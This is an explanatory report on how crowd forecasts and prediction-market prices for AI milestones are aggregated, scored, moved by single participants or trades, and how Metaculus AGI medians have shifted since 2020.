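# Stability and calibration of crowd and market forecasts of AI milestones

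## What are crowd and market forecasts of AI milestones?

Several websites publish running estimates of when, or whether, artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. These milestones range from large, distant ones, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system as capable as a person at most intellectual work), to small, near-term ones, such as a particular company's model placing first in a public ranking at the end of the month. Each estimate combines many people's judgments and can change whenever one of them enters a new forecast or makes a trade.

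Some of these sites are forecasting platforms, which collect probabilities from their users and combine them without trading. Others are prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. If a $1 contract trades at 65 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 65%.

### The sites and the people on them

Metaculus is the main forecasting platform in this report. Two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, started it, and anyone can sign up and enter a probability. It publishes a "community prediction", which is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus says in its FAQ that it is neither a market nor an opinion poll. Users state what they expect to happen, not what they would like, and they build a track record as questions resolve.

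Metaculus users don't stake money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their rewards as leaderboards, medals, some tournament prizes, and the pleasure of being right and contributing to a public resource, much as Wikipedia editors do. The cash prizes are modest. Metaculus (2026) offered $5,000 in total for a tournament running from late August 2026 to the new year. The points reward honest forecasts. By the arithmetic in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points for saying 80% and only 21 for saying 90%. But users receive their scores when a question resolves, meaning that the site officially settles it according to its written criteria, so someone forecasting a milestone in the 2030s waits years for a few points.

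Manifold is a play-money prediction market. New users get 1,000 mana, a currency they cannot convert to cash, and they compete for reputation. Anyone can open a market on anything and decide how it resolves, though moderators can overturn the decision in exceptional cases. An automated market maker, a formula that quotes prices and takes the other side of a trade, lets users bet even when no one else wants to.

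Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain. On Polymarket, a dollar of collateral creates one Yes share and one No share. Users trade these shares with one another until the market resolves, after which the winning share redeems for $1 and the other is worth nothing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member judges whether the criteria have been met. On many Polymarket contracts, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have a limited time to dispute it, and disputes are decided through a separate system called UMA.

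Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) tracked nearly 12,000 active Polymarket accounts for six weeks. The median account placed 46 trades, at about $6.50 each, and roughly broke even. Of the 11% of accounts that placed 1,000 trades or more, a third lost over $1,000, while 27% gained that much. CBS News's *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (2026) covers an advocacy group's finding that the top 1% of accounts made 91% of the profits from Polymarket bets on the 2026 US midterm elections.

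Kalshi's crowd is also skewed. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) used the exchange's records of its 2024 election markets and found that 86% of traders were male and half were under 30. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. On Metaculus, each person contributes one forecast to the median, regardless of experience or confidence. In a market, people who bring more money and trade more often have more influence on the price, which, as Crane and Strumpf stress, is not an average of participants' beliefs.

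Both studies describe people who trade on high-volume events, mostly elections and sports, and people who trade AI contracts may differ from them. AI contracts are a small part of trading on these exchanges. Sports alone made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's in January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten. In April 2026 the two exchanges together handled nearly $24 billion. Their contracts on which AI model would rank first in November had drawn about $1.95 million by the 24th of that month.

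### Three forms of question

The simplest form is a yes-or-no question with a deadline. In December 2024 the Metaculus user RyanBeck asked *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (2024). The community prediction was 5% when the question had 355 forecasters, and 1% around 20 November 2025, when it had 371. Metaculus also ran the question in a tournament that autumn, where it resolved No. Markets list the same kind of question. Kalshi, for example, wrote a contract on whether xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind would pause development before a set date, to be settled using the companies' own releases and reporting in *The New York Times*.

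On other questions, forecasters predict a date. Journalists tend to quote one of these, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Each forecaster spreads probability over a range of dates, and the site combines the curves. With 1,741 forecasters, the combined curve had its median in July 2032, meaning an even chance that the system would have arrived by then. The middle half of the probability ran from November 2027 to December 2041, a fourteen-year range that is lost when a headline gives only "2032". Another 1.4% of the probability lay beyond 2199, when the question closes.

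(Questions about a quantity work the same way, with numbers in place of dates. One on Metaculus asks for the highest score that any system will achieve before 2027 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.)

Both crowd and market forecasts depend on the exact wording of the question. In late 2025, The Information reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds on AGI arriving before or after 2036. That is a few years later than the Metaculus median, but readers can't tell whether the two crowds disagreed about AI or only about the definition of AGI without reading both sets of criteria. Metaculus has had to void a question on when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" because the question didn't define the word.

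The third form is the short contract, which resolves within weeks. Every month Polymarket lists one on which company has the best AI model, and Kalshi lists one on which model is best. Both are resolved using Arena, a site that ranks models by users' comparisons of their responses. On 24 November 2026, with six days to go, Polymarket's price implied a 97.25% chance for Google and 1.45% for Anthropic, according to a tally by the trade site DeFi Rate, *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026).

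Kalshi's and Polymarket's contracts can settle differently. Under the terms in Kalshi's *TOPMODEL*, a contract pays $1 only if the one model it names ranks first at 10:00 a.m. New York time on the chosen date. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the one released earlier. Polymarket's contract covers any eligible model from the company, and Polymarket checks the ranking two hours later. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket while every model Kalshi had listed lost. DeFi Rate's table shows that July and September also produced a winner on one exchange and none on the other. Adding up Kalshi's prices for Google's models therefore underestimates Google's chances whenever Kalshi has left a Google contender off its list.

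### Scoring a forecast

Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Ben, answer ten questions on 1 January, each about whether a different AI milestone will happen by 31 December. The horizon, which is the time between a forecast and the resolution of its question, is one year. Ann gives five of the milestones a 20% chance and the other five a 60% chance, while Ben gives all ten a 40% chance. Four of the ten milestones happen by the deadline.

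| Number of questions | Outcome | Ann's forecast | Ann's squared error | Ben's forecast | Ben's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 4 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2 | No | 60% | 0.36 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Mean over all ten | | | **0.20** | | **0.24** |

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen in a share p of cases. Ann is calibrated because one in five of the milestones she gave a 20% chance happened, as did three in five of those she gave 60%. Ben is also calibrated, because he gave ten milestones a 40% chance each and four happened. But he was just repeating the base rate, the overall share of milestones that come true, so his forecasts couldn't help anyone tell which milestones to prepare for.

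The bottom row of the table is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Ben's 0.24 is the base rate times its complement, 0.4 × 0.6. Ann's score is 0.04 lower. That difference is the variance of her forecasts, since each is 0.2 away from the base rate and 0.2 squared is 0.04. So among calibrated forecasters, those who spread their probabilities further from the base rate score better.

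Spread-out forecasts can worsen a forecaster's score if they are not calibrated. A third forecaster who sorts the questions exactly as Ann did, but says 5% and 95% where she said 20% and 60%, scores 0.27. That is worse than Ben's score, even though this forecaster knew which milestones were more likely and Ben did not.

Ben also knew the base rate in advance, which nobody forecasting AI does. Ten questions are far too few to establish calibration. Even if Ann's probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, she would get exactly one yes in one group of five and three in the other only about one time in seven. Real AI questions are not independent, because a single year of fast progress can make many of them resolve to yes together.

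Forecasts are also harder to compare when their horizons differ. If Ann answers the same ten questions again on 1 December, with a horizon of one month, she will probably score better without having become a better forecaster, because by then some of the milestones will have happened and others will have too little time left to happen. When a question asks for a date, nobody knows the horizon until the milestone happens.

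Two other scores are common. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes severely (being wrong at 99% scores −4.6, and at 99.9% it scores −6.9). The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is used for continuous questions, which ask for a date or a quantity. For a date question, it takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the event will have happened by each possible date, and adds up these errors. Metaculus uses a version of the log score for continuous questions instead.

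### What "stable" can mean

People who complain that an AI forecast is unstable may have quite different complaints in mind.

A single participant can move a crowd or market forecast. How easily they can do so depends on how many people take part and, in a market, on how much money is available to trade against a newcomer. Manifold tells its users that more money in a market's pool makes it harder for one person to skew the probability with a big bet.

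Another complaint is that the forecast jumps from day to day. This can happen without any one participant causing it, since a thousand forecasters may read the same announcement and revise their estimates that afternoon. Conversely, a neglected market that anyone could move with a few dollars may stay flat for a month because nobody trades in it.

The last complaint is that the moves tend to reverse. If a forecast climbs from 30% to 45% after every exciting headline and is back near 31% a week later, an attentive reader learns to discount the jump. The number published on the day of the headline was therefore not the best estimate available, even from public information. A forecast that goes from 30% to 45%, stays there, and later drops to 20% on fresh news has moved more, but it can still be a good forecast, because nobody could have predicted which way it would move next.

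A forecast that never changes passes all three tests but can still be useless. Ben, for example, could have left his forecast at 40% all year. On a question with a deadline, that is usually a mistake, because each month in which no lab claims AGI leaves less time for one to do so before the year ends. Forecasts should also change with the news. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* (2025) reported that at the end of 2025, Polymarket's prices gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance for the end of June. Anthropic had the best model on both dates. The 74% may well have been sensible when traders set it, since things with a 26% chance do happen. But Anthropic had already won the February market, and a forecaster who still gave Google a 74% chance on the last day of March would have been ignoring a public ranking.

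## How far can one forecaster or one trade move the number?

One person can move a published forecast directly, by entering a number or making a trade, and indirectly, if other people see the new figure and revise their own. Anyone can calculate the direct effect on Metaculus or Manifold because both sites publish their formulas. The indirect effect is harder to measure, and the best evidence on it comes from two economists who spent five months placing random bets on Manifold.

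### How Metaculus weights its forecasters

Metaculus takes each person's latest forecast, excluding bots and anyone who has withdrawn. It numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. Metaculus has published this formula for years and labels the result "recency_weighted" in its API.

On a yes-or-no question, the site then takes the weighted median of the forecasts as the community prediction. If the forecasts are ordered from lowest to highest probability, the weighted median is the one at which the weights, added up from the low end, reach half the total.

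Date questions need a different method because each forecaster enters a whole curve. Metaculus averages the curves, using the same weights, and takes the median date from the result. (This is not the same as lining up everyone's own median date and picking the middle one.)

On a question with 298 standing forecasts, the newest forecast holds 3.0% of the total weight, compared with 0.3% if all forecasts counted equally. The newest 17 hold 41%, and the newest 23 hold just over half. The oldest 149, half the crowd, hold 0.4% between them. So the number of forecasters displayed beside a question greatly overstates how many people shape the community prediction.

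In general, with N standing forecasts the newest holds a share of roughly 1/(2√N − 1.5).

| Standing forecasts | Weight of the newest | How many of the newest hold half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 3 |
| 50 | 7.9% | 9 |
| 298 | 3.0% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | about 42 |
| 1,741 | 1.2% | about 56 |

A rule of thumb among forecasters is that it takes about √N new forecasts to change the community prediction substantially. The newest √N forecasts hold about two fifths of the total weight, whatever the size of the crowd, because √n changes by about 0.5 across them.

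In April 2022 a forum commenter applied this rule to a Metaculus question about AGI that had 298 forecasters. The square root of 298 is about 17. Nearly that many forecasts had come in over the previous week, and the median had moved from 2043 to 2039. A moderate disagreement between the new and older forecasts could have produced that shift. If the older forecasts gave a 45% chance of AGI by 2039, the newest 17 only had to average 57% for the combined curve to reach 50% at that date.

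A forecast's weight depends on where it ranks from newest to oldest, not on its age. On a question that attracts few new forecasts, one from two years ago may still be among the newest and carry a lot of weight. Forecasters can also move up the ranking without changing their minds, using a button that Metaculus' *FAQ* describes for "reaffirming" a forecast, which enters the same value again with today's date. Someone who reaffirms every week keeps close to the maximum weight one person can have, but is still counted only once.

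Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless its owner renews it, a feature it updated in June 2025. That is about five weeks on a one-year question. It would be about 18 years on the best-known AGI question, the one journalists quote, which opened in 2020 and closes in 2199. The default therefore removes old forecasts regularly from short questions but has little effect on the AGI question.

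When a forecaster withdraws, fewer forecasts remain, so the next one to arrive gets more weight, as the table shows. A withdrawal can also move the community prediction itself. The FAQ gives an example, using a plain median for simplicity, in which Alex says 80%, Bailey says 60% and Cedar says 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind.

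### One extreme forecast and a run of arrivals

Suppose a yes-or-no question has four forecasts, made in the order 20%, 30%, 35% and 40%. Under the Metaculus weights, the community prediction is 35%. A fifth person then forecasts 90%. Their forecast gets 32% of the weight, but the community prediction rises only to 40%. It would also have risen to 40% if they had forecast 45%, because a median depends only on which side of it each forecast falls. With the 90% forecast, a weighted average would have risen from 34% to 52%.

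Then a sixth person also forecasts 90%. The two newcomers together hold 51% of the weight, so the community prediction rises 50 points to 90%, after rising only 5 points when the first newcomer forecast.

A real crowd has more forecasts in between, so the change is more gradual. With 298 standing forecasts, the newest one, however extreme, can move the median only from the 50th percentile of the existing forecasts to about the 52nd. If the newest 17 are all higher than the rest, they move the median to the 85th percentile of the other 281. If the newest 23 are all higher, as could happen if they came from people who had just read the same exciting post, the other forecasts no longer limit the median at all.

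Round numbers make the median move less smoothly. A commenter on *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Metaculus, found that forecasters strongly favor multiples of 5. If many forecasts are at exactly 30%, several new forecasts above that can leave the median unchanged, and then one more like them may move it to 35%.

One forecaster also has little effect on the median of a date question. If all 1,741 forecasters on the best-known AGI question had standing forecasts, the newest would hold 1.2% of the weight. If that forecaster put all their probability before the current median of July 2032, or all of it after, they would shift the median by between six weeks and three months, judging by how the community's probability is spread on either side of that date. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2500 would move the median no further than one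 who expected it in 2060.

The tails of the distribution are easier to move. The crowd gave a 1.4% chance that AGI would arrive after 2199. One new forecaster who put all their probability after that year would raise the figure to about 2.6%. A single forecaster can therefore account for a large part of a small probability, such as the chance of AGI within a year.

### Measuring influence by leaving people out

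The formula gives the most that one forecaster could move the aggregate. Leave-one-out analysis measures how much each forecaster actually moves it, by recomputing the aggregate without that person's forecast and taking the difference.

In the example with five forecasts, deleting either the 90% forecast or the 40% forecast takes the community prediction from 40% back to 35%. Deleting any of the other three changes nothing. So the extreme forecaster and the moderate one next to the median have the same influence, which a search for outliers wouldn't show.

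Comparing a question's median forecast with and without recency weights shows how much recency matters. The documentation for MetaculR, a software package for analyzing Metaculus data, gives both medians for one real question. The median was 71% with recency weights and 76.5% without them, so weighting recent forecasts more heavily lowered it by 5.5 points.

Resampling shows more broadly how different the number might have been with a different set of forecasters. An analyst draws a new crowd at random from the existing forecasts, allowing repeats, computes the aggregate, and does this perhaps a thousand times. If the results range from 25% to 45%, a move from 33% to 37% might be due to which forecasters took part. *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* proposes drawing random crowds of increasing size, starting with one person, to see how accuracy changes. *Wisdom of the crowd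 vs the best of the best* compares the community prediction with what a few accomplished forecasters would have produced on their own.

Resampling a recency-weighted crowd gives more scatter than you would expect from its headcount. A standard measure of this is the effective number of forecasters, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weight shares. Under the Metaculus weights, it is about 63 for 298 forecasters and about 161 for 1,741, so a crowd nearly six times as large has only about two and a half times as many effective forecasters.

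Forecasts from small crowds seem less stable, as one would expect. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looks at past questions and finds that moves in the community prediction are more likely to reverse on questions with fewer predictions.

Resampling draws only on the people who already made forecasts, so it can't show what happens when a news story attracts a different sort of person. Leave-one-out analysis misses the deleted forecaster's influence on anyone who copied them. Metaculus tries to limit copying by hiding the community prediction for a while when a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't anchor later ones. The commenter who counted multiples of 5 also looked for herding on Metaculus, and found little sign of it or that it grew with the size of the crowd. That is mildly reassuring, but the commenter didn't plant a false forecast to test whether others would follow it.

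### What a trade does to a price

In a market, influence depends on money. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes the constant-product rule used by Manifold's automated market maker. The market maker holds a pool of y YES shares and n NO shares, and the price of YES is n/(n + y).

Suppose the pool contains 1,000 YES shares and 1,000 NO shares, so the price is 50%, and a trader spends 100 mana on YES. The market maker turns the mana into 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares and adds them to the pool, which then has 1,100 of each. It then gives the trader enough YES shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 1,000,000. That leaves 909.1 YES shares in the pool, so the trader receives 190.9. The new price is 1,100 / (1,100 + 909.1), or 54.8%.

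If the pool had held 10,000 shares of each kind, the same 100 mana would have moved the price to only 50.5%.

(Manifold's actual rule, called Maniswap, is a generalization that lets a market open at a price other than 50%. For markets that open at 50%, it is identical to the constant-product rule.)

The cost of a 5-point move also depends on the starting price. In the smaller pool, moving the price from 50% to 55% costs about 106 mana. If earlier trades have taken the price to 90%, moving it to 95% costs about 1,360. Moving it from 5% to 10% costs only about 104, even though that doubles the milestone's implied probability.

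Other traders can profit by undoing such a move, but the profit is tiny, so they have little financial incentive to do it quickly. Suppose the event in the example really has a 50% chance. The trader who spent 100 mana holds shares worth 95.5 mana on average, an expected loss of 4.5 mana. Anyone who buys NO until the price is back at 50% can expect to gain the same 4.5 mana. When Rasooly and Rozzi ran their experiment, Manifold let users turn mana into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar, so the reward for finding and fixing the error was less than five cents.

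Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A buyer takes the cheapest offers first, so the price rises only when those run out. If 2,000 shares are on offer at 51 cents, a $1,000 order fills entirely at that price. If the only offers are 100 shares at 51 cents, 100 at 55 and 200 at 60, a $226 order buys all of them, and the next buyer has to pay more than 60 cents.

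How far a trade moves the price therefore depends on the value of standing offers close to the current price at that moment. The total volume traded since the market opened, which news reports often quote, is a poor substitute, because a contract may have had $1 million of trading in its first month and almost no standing offers today. Traders can also cancel their offers when news breaks, so an order book may be thinnest when people most want to know the price.

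### Random bets on 817 markets

In the discussion of the LessWrong post *PSA predictions markets often have very low liquidity*, one person described an encouraging case on Manifold. Somebody manipulated a market that had 78 traders and an unusually large pool, and the price soon returned to 4%. The person describing the case added that a real attacker might be subtler, making several small bets or moving the price by only a few points. Someone in the discussion also suggested trying random trades in inactive markets.

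Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bought YES in the first group until each market's price had risen by 5 percentage points, bought NO in the second until it had fallen by 5 points, and made no trades in the third. They recorded prices hourly from a day before the bet until 30 days after it.

Every market was a yes-or-no question due to resolve by the end of 2025, and each had at least 10 traders, with an average of 27. Many of the questions were about AI and the speed of its development, while others covered elections, wars, sports and the Oscars. The economists skipped any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2.

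They had assigned the groups at random, so any lasting gap in average price between the YES group and the NO group had to come from their bets or from chance. The gap started at 10 points, fell to 7.5 by day 7, and then narrowed much more slowly, to 6.9 by day 30.

Rasooly and Rozzi had planned to stop there, but the effect was still so clear that they measured again at 60 days. The gap was 5.6 points, so 56% of the original disturbance remained two months after a bet costing at most $2. That average includes 46 markets that had already resolved, whose prices should have been near 0% or 100% regardless of the bet. Among the 771 still open, the gap was 5.9 points. The 60-day figure is much less precise than the earlier ones because two months of news had also moved the prices, but its 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points still rules out a full recovery.

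The effects of the upward bets may have lasted somewhat better than those of the downward bets. After a week, the markets the economists had pushed up were still 4.4 points above the untouched markets, and those they had pushed down were 3.1 points below. But the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance.

Rasooly and Rozzi offer a model in which other traders only partly reverse a price change because they are cautious and have limited funds. In their basic simulation, 11 traders with evenly spread opinions and 100 mana each trade against a pool of 1,000 YES and 1,000 NO shares. An outsider then pushes the price from 50% to 55%. Traders who already thought 50% was too high buy more NO, and some who held YES sell, but the price moves only about 40% of the way back to 50%.

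The second reason is that traders learn from the price. A trader who sees 55% may think the last buyer knew something and raise their own estimate. The more weight traders give to the price, the longer the disturbance lasts. If they all adopt the price as their own estimate, the disturbance never fades, because no one is left who disagrees with the price.

The model also implies that a market should better resist being moved if it has more traders, if its traders broadly agree to begin with, or if they can find a probability elsewhere. The gaps measured after one week in the experiment give some support to this.

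| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the bet | 4.9 points | 8.1 points |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 points | 8.4 points |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 points | 8.1 points |

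All five differences are in the predicted direction, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these features at random, so questions that are also on Metaculus, for example, may differ from the rest in other ways. The finding that none of these groups came close to a full correction seems more solid. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the disturbance remained after a week.

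The earlier bets used play money, so the results might not hold for real money. Manifold briefly made it possible to check. In September 2024 it announced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could redeem for US dollars at about one to one, less a 5% fee. The markets otherwise worked almost identically. Between December 2024 and February 2025, Rasooly and Rozzi placed bets in 110 Sweepcash markets, this time moving prices by 4 points so that repeated 5-point jumps wouldn't reveal the experiment. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175.25.

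The starting gap of 8 points shrank over the following days, but on every day measured, prices were higher in the markets where the researchers had bet YES. Prices seemed to correct faster than in the play-money markets as a whole, but that may be because the Sweepcash markets were busier. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, traders had undone 43% of the shock with Sweepcash and 51% with mana. With 110 markets, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether redeemable money helped. The follow-up also ended early because Manifold shut down Sweepcash trading on the last day of data collection.

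### Why earlier studies found that shocks vanish

Before this experiment, most researchers thought that traders quickly undo manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi quote a 2004 review by the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, which found little effect on prices "except during a short transition phase". Two earlier field experiments had also supported this view.

In a study published in 1998, the economist Colin Camerer bet on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled the bets about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds was gone within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two related markets on the 2000 US presidential election at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange for research. Neither study found the lasting effect that appeared on Manifold.

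Rasooly and Rozzi think the racetrack differs from Manifold in important ways. Races are frequent, so bettors probably have a shared sense of what the odds on a given horse ought to be, and in the model a price is hard to move away from a figure that everyone agrees on. Bettors also learn the result within minutes. Camerer withdrew his money, while the Manifold bets stayed in place. The Iowa experiment's 15 bets in two linked markets are too few to detect a modest effect weeks later, after ordinary news has moved the price.

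Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that the modest size of their bets helped the price changes last. If a market goes from 40% to 45%, the new price still looks reasonable, so traders have no reason to bet against it. A jump to 90% would invite them to do so. This could explain why the dramatic attempts that people remember tend to fail, but Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't test it because their shocks were all almost the same size.

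A determined manipulator might do better than they did, because they placed only a single bet in each market. Someone with a motive could return whenever the price slipped, vary the amounts, or post persuasive comments. Even so, such a person might not mislead anyone. In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, studied managers who could base decisions on a market price. When manipulators were active, the managers made too little use of the information that the price still contained. Suspicion of manipulation alone led them to worse decisions, even in markets where nobody was manipulating the price.

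For AI milestones, the most relevant limit of the Manifold experiment is that it excluded questions resolving after 2025. Rasooly and Rozzi left these out because they considered very long-run markets less representative of what other platforms offer. They acknowledged that such markets, for example those resolving in 2030, may be relatively easy to manipulate. Many AGI markets are similarly long-run. Traders disagree widely about the answer, and a person who corrects the price may have to wait years to be paid, so the effect of a stray bet would probably last longer there than in the markets in the experiment.

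Rasooly and Rozzi also left out the largest markets, where moving a price by 4 points costs far more. That cost will deter most people. But if someone does pay it, other traders need just as much money to reverse the move, and they may take such a large bet as a sign that the buyer knows something. Based on their model, Rasooly and Rozzi therefore expect a shock of a given size to last longer in a large market than in a small one, though this conjecture would be expensive to test.

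## How much have AI milestone forecasts moved, and after what?

Two Metaculus questions have run since 2020, long enough to show how forecasts of distant AI milestones change over several years. In both, forecasters predict when someone will announce a "general" AI system. Each question defines that system by a list of tests, so forecasters have to predict when a system will pass those tests, even if they define AGI differently.

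### What the two questions require

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), is about a "weakly general" system that can do four things a typical college graduate finds easy. The stricter question opened seven months later. Its four tasks are harder, though at least some people can do each of them, according to the copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

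| Question | Criterion | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on questions that need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Generally counted as met |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT math from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training condition almost impossible to check |
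| Weakly general | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| AGI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| AGI | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, using a robot | No accepted demonstration |
| AGI | Average 90% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | Met |
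| AGI | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Probably within reach, but developers rarely report it |

A single unified system has to pass every test on the list. A developer can't bolt together four specialized programs.

The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, last ran in 2019, so someone now has to judge whether another test is equivalent. Metaculus's administrators have read the criterion as requiring judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this criterion the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for AGI, but for Turing's test it could list only results from earlier GPT models.

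The SAT criterion's limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is now harder to meet than its math requirement. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, so it can clearly do high-school math. But companies train their models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams.

The remaining criterion is the Atari game. *The Threshold of Weak AGI*, published by the news aggregator gentic.news, reports that Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted it as the only one left, though the aggregator is not a strong source. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. These results suggest that the Atari game may no longer be much of an obstacle. The criterion may be unmet mainly because no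 company has much to gain from running the test.

The model car requirement looks more like a real obstacle. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (November 2026) quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. But a single demonstration would meet Metaculus's requirement, so a system could pass without being generally capable at robotics.

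The stricter question can resolve in three ways, listed in Manifold's copy of it. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every criterion, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it would, or the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Public claims matter because of the second route. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Nvidia's chief executive said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* adds that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and that its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet that definition without being able to build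 a toy Ferrari, which the question requires.

Neither question seems to have resolved. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) did not list the weakly-general forecast among its settled predictions on 4 September 2026, and the site was still filing news under it in early November. The stricter question was open in March, and nothing since then has met its robot criterion.

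### The medians since 2020

The table below gives median dates, with the middle half of the probability in brackets where a copy of the page shows it. The Metaculus figures come from stored copies of the two questions, and Scott Alexander reported the earliest weakly-general figures in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The earliest AGI figure comes from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) and is much less reliable, because the article gives neither an exact date nor a link to the forecast.

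| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | AGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2033 | about 2070 | Astral Codex Ten; TechBullion |
| About 2021 to early April 2022 | 2040s | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| Undated, probably 2023 | Oct 2025 | | Manifold |
| Before December 2024 | Oct 2027 (Dec 2025 to Mar 2032) | Jul 2032 | Metaculus |
| 21 December 2024 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 to Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
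| February 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 to Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 to Jun 2030) | Jul 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) | Metaculus; Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 to Jun 2045) | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
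| About March 2026 | Apr 2028 | Aug 2032 | Longterm Wiki |

These are snapshots, so they can miss a rise and fall between two dates. They also end before GPT-6 Astra came out and before the alarm of November 2026.

### April 2022

The sharpest move on record happened in April 2022, when the median forecast for weakly general AI fell to 2033 in about a week. The median had been 2033 in 2020, then drifted later and spent about a year in the 2040s. Alexander called the fall the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, but noted that it only returned the median to its earlier date.

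Just before the forecast fell, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made images from written descriptions, and Google announced PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind also published the Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers could train better models with the same computing power.

Alexander wasn't convinced that these developments were enough to explain why the expected wait for weakly general AI had dropped from about 20 years to about 10. They didn't seem to him more important than the first DALL-E or GPT-3, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. If each such development cut the remaining time in half, the earlier ones should have done so too.

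Alexander's other explanation was social influence. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read LessWrong, a forum focused heavily on AI risk. At the start of April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, posted an essay there saying he was now extremely pessimistic and expected AI to kill probably everyone relatively soon. Alexander thought the essay said little new about when AI would arrive, but that its emotional framing affected readers more than earlier arguments had. He worried about an information cascade, in which people take one another's alarm as evidence and grow more confident without anyone having learned anything. As a loose precedent, an earlier debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent. Alexander didn't decide between the two explanations.

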